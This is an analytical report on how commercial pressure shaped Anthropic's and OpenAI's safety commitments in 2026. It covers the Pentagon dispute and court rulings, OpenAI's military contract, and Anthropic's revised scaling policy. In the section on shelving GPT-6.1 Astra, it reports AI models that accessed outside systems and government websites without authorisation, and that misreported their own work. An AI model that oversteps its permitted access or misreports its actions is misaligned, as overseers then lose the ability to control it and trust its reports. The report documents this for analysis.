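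On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read the 2018 law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, even with good motives. He accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic has no remote off switch, but that didn't settle the matter, because the company shapes each new version of Claude and the Pentagon can't keep using old ones for ever. He also took seriously the prospect of restricted AI "shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

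The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's opinions about AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She noted that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would also have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk becoming a national security threat.

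Both rulings can stand because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors remain blocked, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. The appeals ruling is more worrying for other companies. A supplier can avoid the kind of case Lin decided by refusing quietly, but under Katsas's reasoning, even a polite, private refusal of a contract term could be enough to receive the label.

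On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch.

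### What the refusal cost

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, cited an estimate of about 1% of annual revenue, which seems to count the full $200 million against a single year. Spread over two years, the contract was worth at most $100 million a year. Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* put Anthropic's run-rate revenue at about $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks before. The contract was therefore at most about 0.5% of annual revenue, or 0.7% using the $14 billion figure.

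Anthropic's executives gave much larger numbers in sworn statements, which The Standard summarised.

| Revenue at stake | Amount per year | Share of run-rate revenue at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-owned customers, 2025 | $300 million to $500 million | 6% to 10% |
| Pentagon contract at its ceiling | $100 million | 0.5% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | over $150 million | 0.8% |
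| All expected public-sector sales | over $500 million | 2.6% |
| "Multiple billions", read as $2 billion to $5 billion | $2 billion to $5 billion | 11% to 26% |

The last row comes from Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief. He expected the company to lose hundreds of millions of dollars from defence work alone in 2026, and possibly billions if other customers became wary. He also thought it could lose half or all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers. He and his colleagues were asking a court for emergency relief and had to show serious harm, so they had a reason to stress the worst case.

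They named specific deals. One partner switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, which ended Anthropic's hopes of over $100 million in sales. Talks with financial institutions worth about $180 million ran into trouble. One customer paused a $15 million contract, and another halved a $10 million one. These add up to about $300 million, but $280 million of that was business Anthropic only hoped to win. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* adds that a drug company asked to cut ten months from its contract. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it.

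To judge whether the company could afford to refuse, we need to estimate the retaliation as it looked in early March, before any court intervened. The table below shows three possible outcomes over one year, excluding the lost contract. The probabilities are guesses, and the $5 billion is the top of the range in the previous table.

| Outcome | Further revenue lost | Assumed chance | Expected loss |
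|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies stop buying | $0.4 billion | 60% | $0.24 billion |
| Contractors and nervous customers leave too | $5 billion | 35% | $1.75 billion |
| Chip and cloud suppliers cut Anthropic off | $19 billion | 5% | $0.95 billion |
| **Total** | | **100%** | **$2.94 billion** |

On these assumptions, the expected retaliation cost is about 29 times the contract's annual value. Even if a supplier cut-off were impossible and a boycott by federal agencies correspondingly more likely, it would still be about 20 times. Counting only the forgone revenue would therefore have badly underestimated what Anthropic was risking.

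Anthropic had just raised $30 billion, roughly ten times the expected loss. That loss is in revenue, and the lost profit would have been smaller. The company could therefore cover it if about a tenth of the new money was still uncommitted, but its commitments at that date aren't public. It could probably afford the first two outcomes. Its finance chief also expected the dispute to make raising money more expensive, which would have used up some of the remaining money.

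Cash would have been little help with the third outcome. Hegseth's post, read literally, would have stopped Nvidia from selling Anthropic the chips it depends on, and Amazon and Google from renting it computing power, since all three do business with the military. The law protected Anthropic better. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower than the post. Three weeks later, Lin's order suspended the wider ban. A company that can expect a fair hearing in court needs less cash to refuse a government than one that can't.

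Anthropic's sales grew, despite fears that they would collapse. Its revenue was $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Kahn reported $16.28 billion for the first half of the year, which implies about $11.5 billion in the second quarter, 2.4 times as much as in the first. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in February, and O'Brien (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion by June.

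The threat may still have been serious despite this growth, because the court suspended most of the measures within a month and sales might have grown even faster without the dispute. But Anthropic may have lost very little profit. Particle News reported that customer demand was straining the company's supply of computing power, so Anthropic could probably sell any capacity that a departing customer freed up. The refusal also brought in new customers. In the days after it, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store, and Anthropic announced a record number of sign-ups. A lesser-known company, or one with idle capacity, would have had less to offset its losses.

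### Investors push for a settlement

Investor pressure began within days of the refusal. Amodei discussed the dispute with Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, contacted Anthropic's executives and talked to other investors about possible solutions, and some backers approached people they knew in the Trump administration. According to Reuters, they wanted to avoid a ban covering all Pentagon contractors. Some were frustrated that Amodei had antagonised officials, and a person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

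Few of the large backers defended Anthropic in public. Albergotti reported that Jassy declined to take its side when the company came up at a meeting with Hegseth. Amazon also sells to the government and had a lot to lose by joining the dispute. Silence didn't always mean disapproval, since one investor thought speaking up would inflame the administration and another said Anthropic had asked for silence. A trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia did write to Hegseth to express concern about such designations, without naming Anthropic.

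The six investors Mathews interviewed were divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought the company had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were doing, and regretted that the argument was public. He also expected little financial harm from losing "just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought the refusal would help the company on balance and was right even if it didn't. Most of the six were small holders among some 270 investors, so their views are weak evidence of what Amazon or Google wanted.

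None of this changed the two limits. On 5 March Amodei still described them as the only exceptions he wanted, and Anthropic later defended them in both courts. If investors had any effect, it was on his manner. He apologised for the leaked memo, stressed how much Anthropic and the Pentagon had in common, and offered to supply Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. But he had his own reasons for doing so, since he still hoped for a deal and was about to go to court.

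Investors who wanted the dispute with the Pentagon to end also had a reason not to ask Amodei to give in. Some told Reuters that he could not be seen to do so without alienating employees and the customers who had come to Claude because of his stand. There are no reports that any investor threatened to withhold money, and such a threat would have been hard to believe when Anthropic's value was rising so quickly.

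Anthropic held the two limits, though it had already given up most of its other restrictions on military use and had been willing to discuss exceptions in December. The contract wording that Michael called "very close" on 4 March isn't public, so a deal might have narrowed the two limits as well.

### Protected or exposed by a strong product?

Evidence suggests that Anthropic was hard to replace. It was the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, and the military had used Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. Microsoft told the court that some government suppliers might find no alternative. Albergotti concluded that the government needed Anthropic so badly that its founder could stand up to the White House when the heads of much larger companies could not.

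However, the same dependence made the Pentagon more worried about Anthropic's terms. An official who can easily switch suppliers has little reason to care what one of them will allow. By early 2026 other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the military, so ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from those products. Axios judged that the supply chain label was arguably the Pentagon's best tool for doing that. If Anthropic had been a minor supplier, the Pentagon would probably have let the contract lapse.

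Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which made sense only if the Pentagon couldn't do without it, and also to ban Claude, which made sense only if it could. He chose the ban, and OpenAI's agreement on the same day suggests he did so because the Pentagon could replace Claude. Anthropic's lead had been large enough to make the Pentagon dependent on it, but not large enough to rule out a replacement. A developer only slightly ahead of its rivals is quite likely to be in the same position, which is awkward if it wants to refuse its customers.

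A bigger lead might have brought a better result, or it might have led Hegseth to use compulsion. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a more powerful model that it offered for defending computer systems. Within weeks Amodei was discussing cooperation at the White House, and the National Security Agency was using the model. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described the administration in May as defending the label while trying to work out how to adopt Mythos. The stronger product led other parts of the government to deal with Anthropic again, but it didn't persuade the Pentagon, which refused two weeks later to reconsider.

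Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon had also moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and said it would no longer rely on a single provider. Anthropic will have less bargaining power if the two sides ever negotiate again, and so will any other developer that objects to one of the Pentagon's terms.

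## OpenAI: taking the contract a rival refused

On 27 February 2026, hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. This is a clear case of substitution, in which a rival takes a customer that another company refused. OpenAI is also a good test of the slack-resources hypothesis. It weakened several promises in years when it spent more than it earned, but in September 2026 it shelved a model it had planned to start selling within weeks.

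### What OpenAI signed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the deal late that Friday night. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI strikes deal with Pentagon following Claude blacklisting* reported that the deal included the two safety conditions Anthropic had insisted on. Connie LaRossa, who works on national security policy at OpenAI, said the following week that the company's red lines "were the same as Anthropic's", according to Reuters.

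OpenAI's red lines are similar to Anthropic's, but its contract is weaker. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company rules out using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or making high-stakes automated decisions about people, as a "social credit" system would. The contract it quotes allows "all lawful purposes", the wording Anthropic had rejected.

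| | What Anthropic wanted | What OpenAI's contract says |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most uses allowed, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained" monitoring of private information; from 2 March, no deliberate surveillance |
| Autonomous weapons | None until AI is reliable enough | None where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
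| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | None where the same rules require human approval |

The weapons clause forbids OpenAI's models from directing a weapon only if a rule requires human control of that weapon. The Pentagon directive the clause cites requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which is less than requiring a person to approve each attack.

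OpenAI responds that its limits don't rest on the contract alone. The models run only in the cloud, behind safety filters that OpenAI controls and can update, and OpenAI staff with security clearances help oversee their use. This could be an improvement, since Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the deal rules out. That argument is weaker for a drone that keeps a data link to the cloud. OpenAI says it has full discretion over its filters, but the clauses it published don't mention that discretion. If a filter blocked something lawful, the two sides could easily disagree about who was in breach.

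OpenAI also says that later changes in the law can't loosen the limits, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. But the weapons directive is the only rule in the published clauses that is tied to a dated version.

### Three days of criticism

Before the deal, dozens of OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware team, resigned in March, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". Some customers left too. Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday, according to Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. Few people uninstall the app on a normal day, so this doesn't show that OpenAI lost much revenue.

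On 2 March Altman admitted that the company had rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The same day, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a clause against deliberately tracking or monitoring Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

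Amodei had complained that agencies could lawfully buy such data, so the amendment met his main objection to the surveillance terms. It left some room for interpretation because it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance and begins with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The amendment did not change the weapons clause.

OpenAI didn't need the money. On the day of the deal, it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. The value of the classified work isn't public, but even a contract as large as the $200 million ceiling on its 2025 agreement would have been under 0.2% of that sum. OpenAI said it signed because the military needs strong AI and because a deal might calm the conflict between the Pentagon and AI developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms and opposed the supply chain risk label for Anthropic.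 It may also have feared that it too would face retaliation if it refused.

### What does a refusal achieve if a rival says yes?

The effect of a refusal depends on what the rival does. Let *H* be the harm a use would cause if the first company supplied it on the customer's terms, *p* the chance that a rival steps in, *t* the share of the period in which the rival supplies the customer, and *u* the harm under the rival's terms as a fraction of *H*. Then:

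**harm prevented = *H* × (1 − *p* × *t* × *u*)**

If an equally capable rival immediately accepts the terms the customer wanted, *p*, *t* and *u* all equal 1 and the refusal prevents nothing. If the rival is less careful than the first company would have been, *u* is above 1 and the refusal makes things worse.

In Anthropic's case *p* was 1. The six-month phase-out meant that the Pentagon never went without AI, and the State Department switched to OpenAI within days. The direct effect of Anthropic's refusal on harm therefore depended almost entirely on *u*, that is, on the terms OpenAI obtained.

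Those terms are some evidence that a refusal can help even when a rival takes the contract. By 2 March the Pentagon had accepted a written limit on buying Americans' data for surveillance, despite Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use". Anthropic's public refusal had drawn attention to such purchases and given OpenAI's staff and customers a standard to hold the company to. But OpenAI might have asked for the clause anyway. The leaked terms of Google's April deal include no such limit on purchased data, so a refusal may set a minimum for the next supplier but not for the whole industry.

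Refusing can also make trouble for the customer. The Pentagon had to move work off Claude and defend two lawsuits, and an official who expects the same trouble next time might accept a limit instead. Switching is more disruptive when the product is deeply built in, because military software built around one model has to be tested again, while an office chatbot is easy to replace. It is less disruptive if the customer keeps several suppliers, as the Pentagon has since done.

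There is also a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on consequences. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist offered a job researching chemical weapons. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job, so accepting would probably slow the research. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because people are responsible for their own actions in a way they aren't for other people's. If that holds for companies, Anthropic had a reason to refuse even if OpenAI's models then did the same work.

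The example can also support OpenAI's choice, since a careful supplier that takes the contract may prevent more harm than one that refuses it. But that supplier must still be able to object later. OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. To do so, it would have to confront the same government that had tried to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers, and OpenAI's models would by then be built into the government's work.

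Substitution also gives each company an excuse, since each could say that its own refusal would change nothing. That was true only as long as the others were willing to sign. If OpenAI, Google and xAI had all insisted on Anthropic's limits, the Pentagon would have had no comparable American supplier.

### Promises made while raising money

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm to raise capital and capped investors' profits. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole company. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

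OpenAI's need for capital grew quickly, as its announcements, SoftBank's disclosures and reporting by CNBC make clear.

| Year | Revenue | Loss or cash used | Main funding announced | Investors' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2 billion run-rate at year end | Not public | Reported $10 billion from Microsoft | Returns limited by the profit cap |
| 2024 | About $3.7 billion | Loss of about $5 billion | $6.6 billion | Could ask for money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years |
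| 2025 | $13.1 billion | $8 billion in cash | Up to $40 billion, led by SoftBank | SoftBank could cut its part to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year |
| Early 2026 | About $2 billion a month | Not public | $110 billion | $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depended on further conditions |

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI continued safety research elsewhere in the company, but dropped the pledge in its original form after ten months.

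The pledge should have become easier to keep every year. By OpenAI's own figures, its computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the 2025 total. (The pledge may also have covered capacity that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which would make the share larger.) But the team needed the computing power while it was still scarce, and every chip it used couldn't be used to train or run a product.

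Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, calls this pattern "ethics suppression", meaning that a company's ethical oversight still exists on paper but has lost influence over decisions. Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that stronger competition can weaken oversight in this way, for example by leaving too little time for reviews. The study relies on public documents and includes no AI developer free of competition, so it can't show that competition was the cause. The pledge fits the description because OpenAI never publicly withdrew it.

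Investors' influence on the profit cap is much easier to see, because they attached conditions and deadlines to their money. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become an ordinary for-profit company with a public-benefit purpose, which would have ended the nonprofit's control. Critics objected, and OpenAI announced in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, that the nonprofit would stay in charge. OpenAI removed the cap in a restructuring it completed in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26% of the shares and Microsoft got about 27%, but the nonprofit kept the right to appoint the company's board.

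OpenAI had therefore dropped the profit cap and narrowed the nonprofit's role, as the slack-resources hypothesis predicts. Missing the deadline could have cost OpenAI $10 billion from SoftBank in a year when it used $8 billion in cash, and the 2024 investors could have asked for their $6.6 billion back. But the company was short of money largely because of its own plans. In November 2025 Altman put its commitments to data centres and chips at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, more than 100 times that year's revenue. The nonprofit kept control because two state officials had the power to object, a reason unrelated to OpenAI's finances.

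OpenAI also changed its safety rules to account for competition. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. In April 2025 the company added that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

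The clause writes the substitution argument into policy: withholding a dangerous capability prevents less harm if it is already on sale elsewhere. But the least careful developer can then lower everyone's standards, especially if several companies adopt similar clauses, as Anthropic later did in its own way. The clause requires a public announcement, which makes it harder to use quietly, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have used it.

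### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI slowed its training, while its main rival, Anthropic, did not slow down. An unreleased OpenAI model had accessed outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident and held back larger runs until 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced these measures, Anthropic had insisted its safeguards were good enough to carry on.

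On 28 September OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was also more deceptive, sometimes misreporting what it had or hadn't done. She said it was also more prone to act without asking permission and to try to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models instead.

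OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of what cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra cost, but the forgone revenue was probably modest. The model it would have replaced, GPT-6 Astra, had been on sale for less than a month, as Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer for an upgrade. If GPT-6.1 Astra had raised revenue by 5% for all seven weeks, it would have brought in about $160 million more at the spring rate of $2 billion a month, or 0.7% of a year's revenue. Revenue had probably grown by September, which would raise the dollar figure but not the percentage.

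Even that may be too high, because OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. A company turning customers away gains less from a more attractive product. OpenAI also went ahead with the other 6.1 models. It published a safety report for one, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, and sold GPT-6.1 Sol before replacing it with 6.2.

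The pauses and the new safeguards probably cost OpenAI more than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra did. The week before it shelved that model, OpenAI had stopped training its most advanced models altogether until it had better safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The monitoring it introduced in August adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike the 20% it promised in 2023, this is a running cost of using the models, and OpenAI can't easily put it off.

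OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that lies about its work. The company had just admitted that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Another incident could have cost far more than $160 million. OpenAI had not refused any customer a contract, so nobody had a motive to retaliate. Altman's fellow executives were also due at the White House the next day to discuss AI safety. OpenAI could easily afford this refusal, which may even have saved it money.

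It still matters that OpenAI's safety staff could stop a launch planned for the following weeks while the company was racing Anthropic. Their objections had more influence than Frimpong's account of ethics suppression suggests they would. But OpenAI set the standard itself and decided whether the model had met it.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote on 30 November that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", in an essay quoted by The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). They called for shared limits for all developers, since one that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI's own results that autumn suggest it lost little. It reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost,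 according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). OpenAI also charged 20% less for the new model than for GPT-6 Astra.

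## Anthropic's promise to pause, and why it was dropped

In September 2023 Anthropic promised not to train or release models that it couldn't make safe enough. It withdrew the promise on 24 February 2026, two days before it refused the Pentagon's terms. Keeping the promise could have meant holding back its own product while rivals improved theirs, and Anthropic cited those rivals as a main reason for the change. It now promises to delay a very advanced model only if it has a clear lead or if all its close rivals have strong safeguards. The first condition brings Anthropic close to the view that a careful developer must be ahead of its rivals to be able to pause.

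### The 2023 promise

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) describes the original version as a set of "if-then" commitments. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities. If a model passed a set level, later called a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards in place or stop. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, calls the requirement to stop the only commitment in the policy that bound the company.

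Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-3, which it described in detail, was mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons, and included filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic also promised to meet the requirements of ASL-4 and above, but left them largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

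Anthropic hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage rivals to adopt similar rules. It also expected some later safeguards to be too hard for one company, and hoped governments would be helping by then. The first two hopes largely came true. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had its ASL-3 safeguards ready and switched them on in May 2025, at what it called reasonable cost, so it never had to show that it would pause.

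Anthropic had loosened smaller commitments before 2026. In October 2024, after finishing one full round of testing three days late, it doubled the maximum gap between rounds to six months. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level before building models at the level below. In the month it activated the ASL-3 safety level, it stopped requiring that level to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It gave a sensible reason each time, for example that rushing makes tests worse, but these changes show how easily a company can revise a promise it made to itself.

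### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards for the most dangerous models are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The change ended Anthropic's promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell short.

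Anthropic replaced the promise with more disclosure. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". One goal, set in February 2026, was to find ways around its own weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and met the goal in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

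The company also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must get an outside review if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see an almost complete version of the report and are allowed to criticise the company publicly, but not to reveal confidential information.

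Anthropic kept some of the old policy. It says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, keep a senior officer in charge of the policy, let staff report violations anonymously, and not use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. If it justifies going ahead with a model largely by pointing to risks that rivals create anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board, must both approve the report. These rules make it harder for Anthropic to take risks quietly, but it can still report that a model is dangerous, get the necessary approval, and release it.

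### When Anthropic must delay

The remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A, "Commitments Related to Competitors". They apply only to highly capable models, roughly those that can speed up AI research dramatically. A model that made biological weapons easier to build, but did little for AI research, would not trigger them.

One commitment applies only if Anthropic has developed such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic must then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

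Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay until it can.

In short:

**duty to delay = highly capable model AND ((clear lead AND no strong safety argument) OR (all close rivals safe AND Anthropic less safe))**

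Anthropic also promises a "significant effort" to match any much better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar cost. But it doesn't promise to delay anything in the meantime.

Suppose, for example, that Anthropic builds a highly capable model while its nearest rival is 12 months behind, and counts a lead as significant if it is longer than three months. If the safeguards need six more months, Anthropic must wait six months and can then continue with about half its lead left. If they need 18 months, it has to wait only about nine. By then the rival is three months behind, so the lead is no longer significant and Anthropic can go ahead without the safeguards.

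In a level race, Anthropic and three rivals are all about to build such a model. Because Anthropic has no clear lead, whether it must delay depends on the rivals' safeguards. If all three can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match them before it continues. If only two can, or if Anthropic can't tell how careful the third is, it has no duty to delay.

If a single rival already has a highly capable model, Anthropic has no duty to delay while its own models are below that threshold. Once Anthropic has such a model but still trails, it must match the rival's protections or wait, unless the rival is careless, in which case it may proceed without waiting.

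Anthropic may therefore continue development when a careless rival is level with it, the situation in which the 2023 promise would have set it back most. If it has a longer lead, it must pause for longer. In effect, Anthropic decides how long it can pause by how many months its capabilities are ahead, and the rule doesn't take its cash into account.

### A moving threshold

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February 2026 without changing the duties in Appendix A, but it has twice redefined which models count as "highly capable" and so trigger those duties.

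The threshold in version 3.0 covered a model that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. In version 3.1, from 2 April, Anthropic changed the threshold so that it is met if its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress is at least twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI. In version 3.4, from 8 July, Anthropic added that progress must also be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it had seen before AI began to help significantly.

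The extra comparison can make a large difference. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was 100, and progress would since have slowed to 60 without AI but is actually running at 130. Progress is then about 2.2 times as fast as it would have been without AI, which is enough to meet version 3.1's threshold. But it is only 1.3 times the earlier record, which is too little to meet version 3.4's. Anthropic argued that AI that only offsets a slowdown needn't lead to runaway progress, which the threshold is meant to detect. That is reasonable, but the duties to delay may begin later as a result.

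The other revisions matter less for a pause. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in cases that Appendix A doesn't cover. Anthropic said it had always been free to do so and was only making this clearer. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.4 also guaranteed a completely unredacted Risk Report to at least 200 employees, down from all staff with regular clearance. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed that version as current.

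*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, the company had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it wasn't certain. It said it was still "evaluating the implications".

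Anthropic probably has no duty to delay under Appendix A, even if it is about to build a highly capable model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra a week after the announcement and reported that it beat Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor is close. It would also struggle to show that every close rival has the risks under control, since OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems that year. Anthropic voluntarily delayed training its next model that month.

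### The argument against pausing alone

Anthropic's case for version 3.0 starts from the claim that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped to work on safeguards while the others carried on, the careful one would fall behind and could no longer study the most advanced models or influence how others build them. It wrote that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that the company didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

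Anthropic claims that a lone pause could do harm, which goes further than the usual substitution argument that it would achieve nothing. This is true only if the world would lose more from Anthropic's absence than it would gain from having one fewer company pushing AI forward.

The answer depends partly on how long the pause lasts. A developer that pauses for three months can still study its existing models, publish research and lobby governments. After three years, its best model would be badly out of date, and many of its researchers and customers would probably have left. The argument is therefore much stronger against an open-ended pause than against a short one. Anthropic could have replaced its promise with one to pause for at most, say, six months per model, but version 3.0 has no such rule.

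The effect of a pause also depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. Nine months later, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admitted that a company at the front can set a better example but "also accelerates the field". If so, a pause by a leading company could slow its competitors a little. He also wrote that a company's example still has some influence when it isn't in the lead, which suggests that Anthropic would keep some influence if it paused. Amodei still opposes a general halt to AI development and wants laws that slow down all leading developers instead.

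Anthropic also changed the policy because tests of dangerous abilities were much harder to interpret than it had expected, and it thought that such unclear evidence would not persuade governments or rivals to act with it. Its models did well on most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that they were safe, but those tests couldn't show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models were available before such studies were finished.

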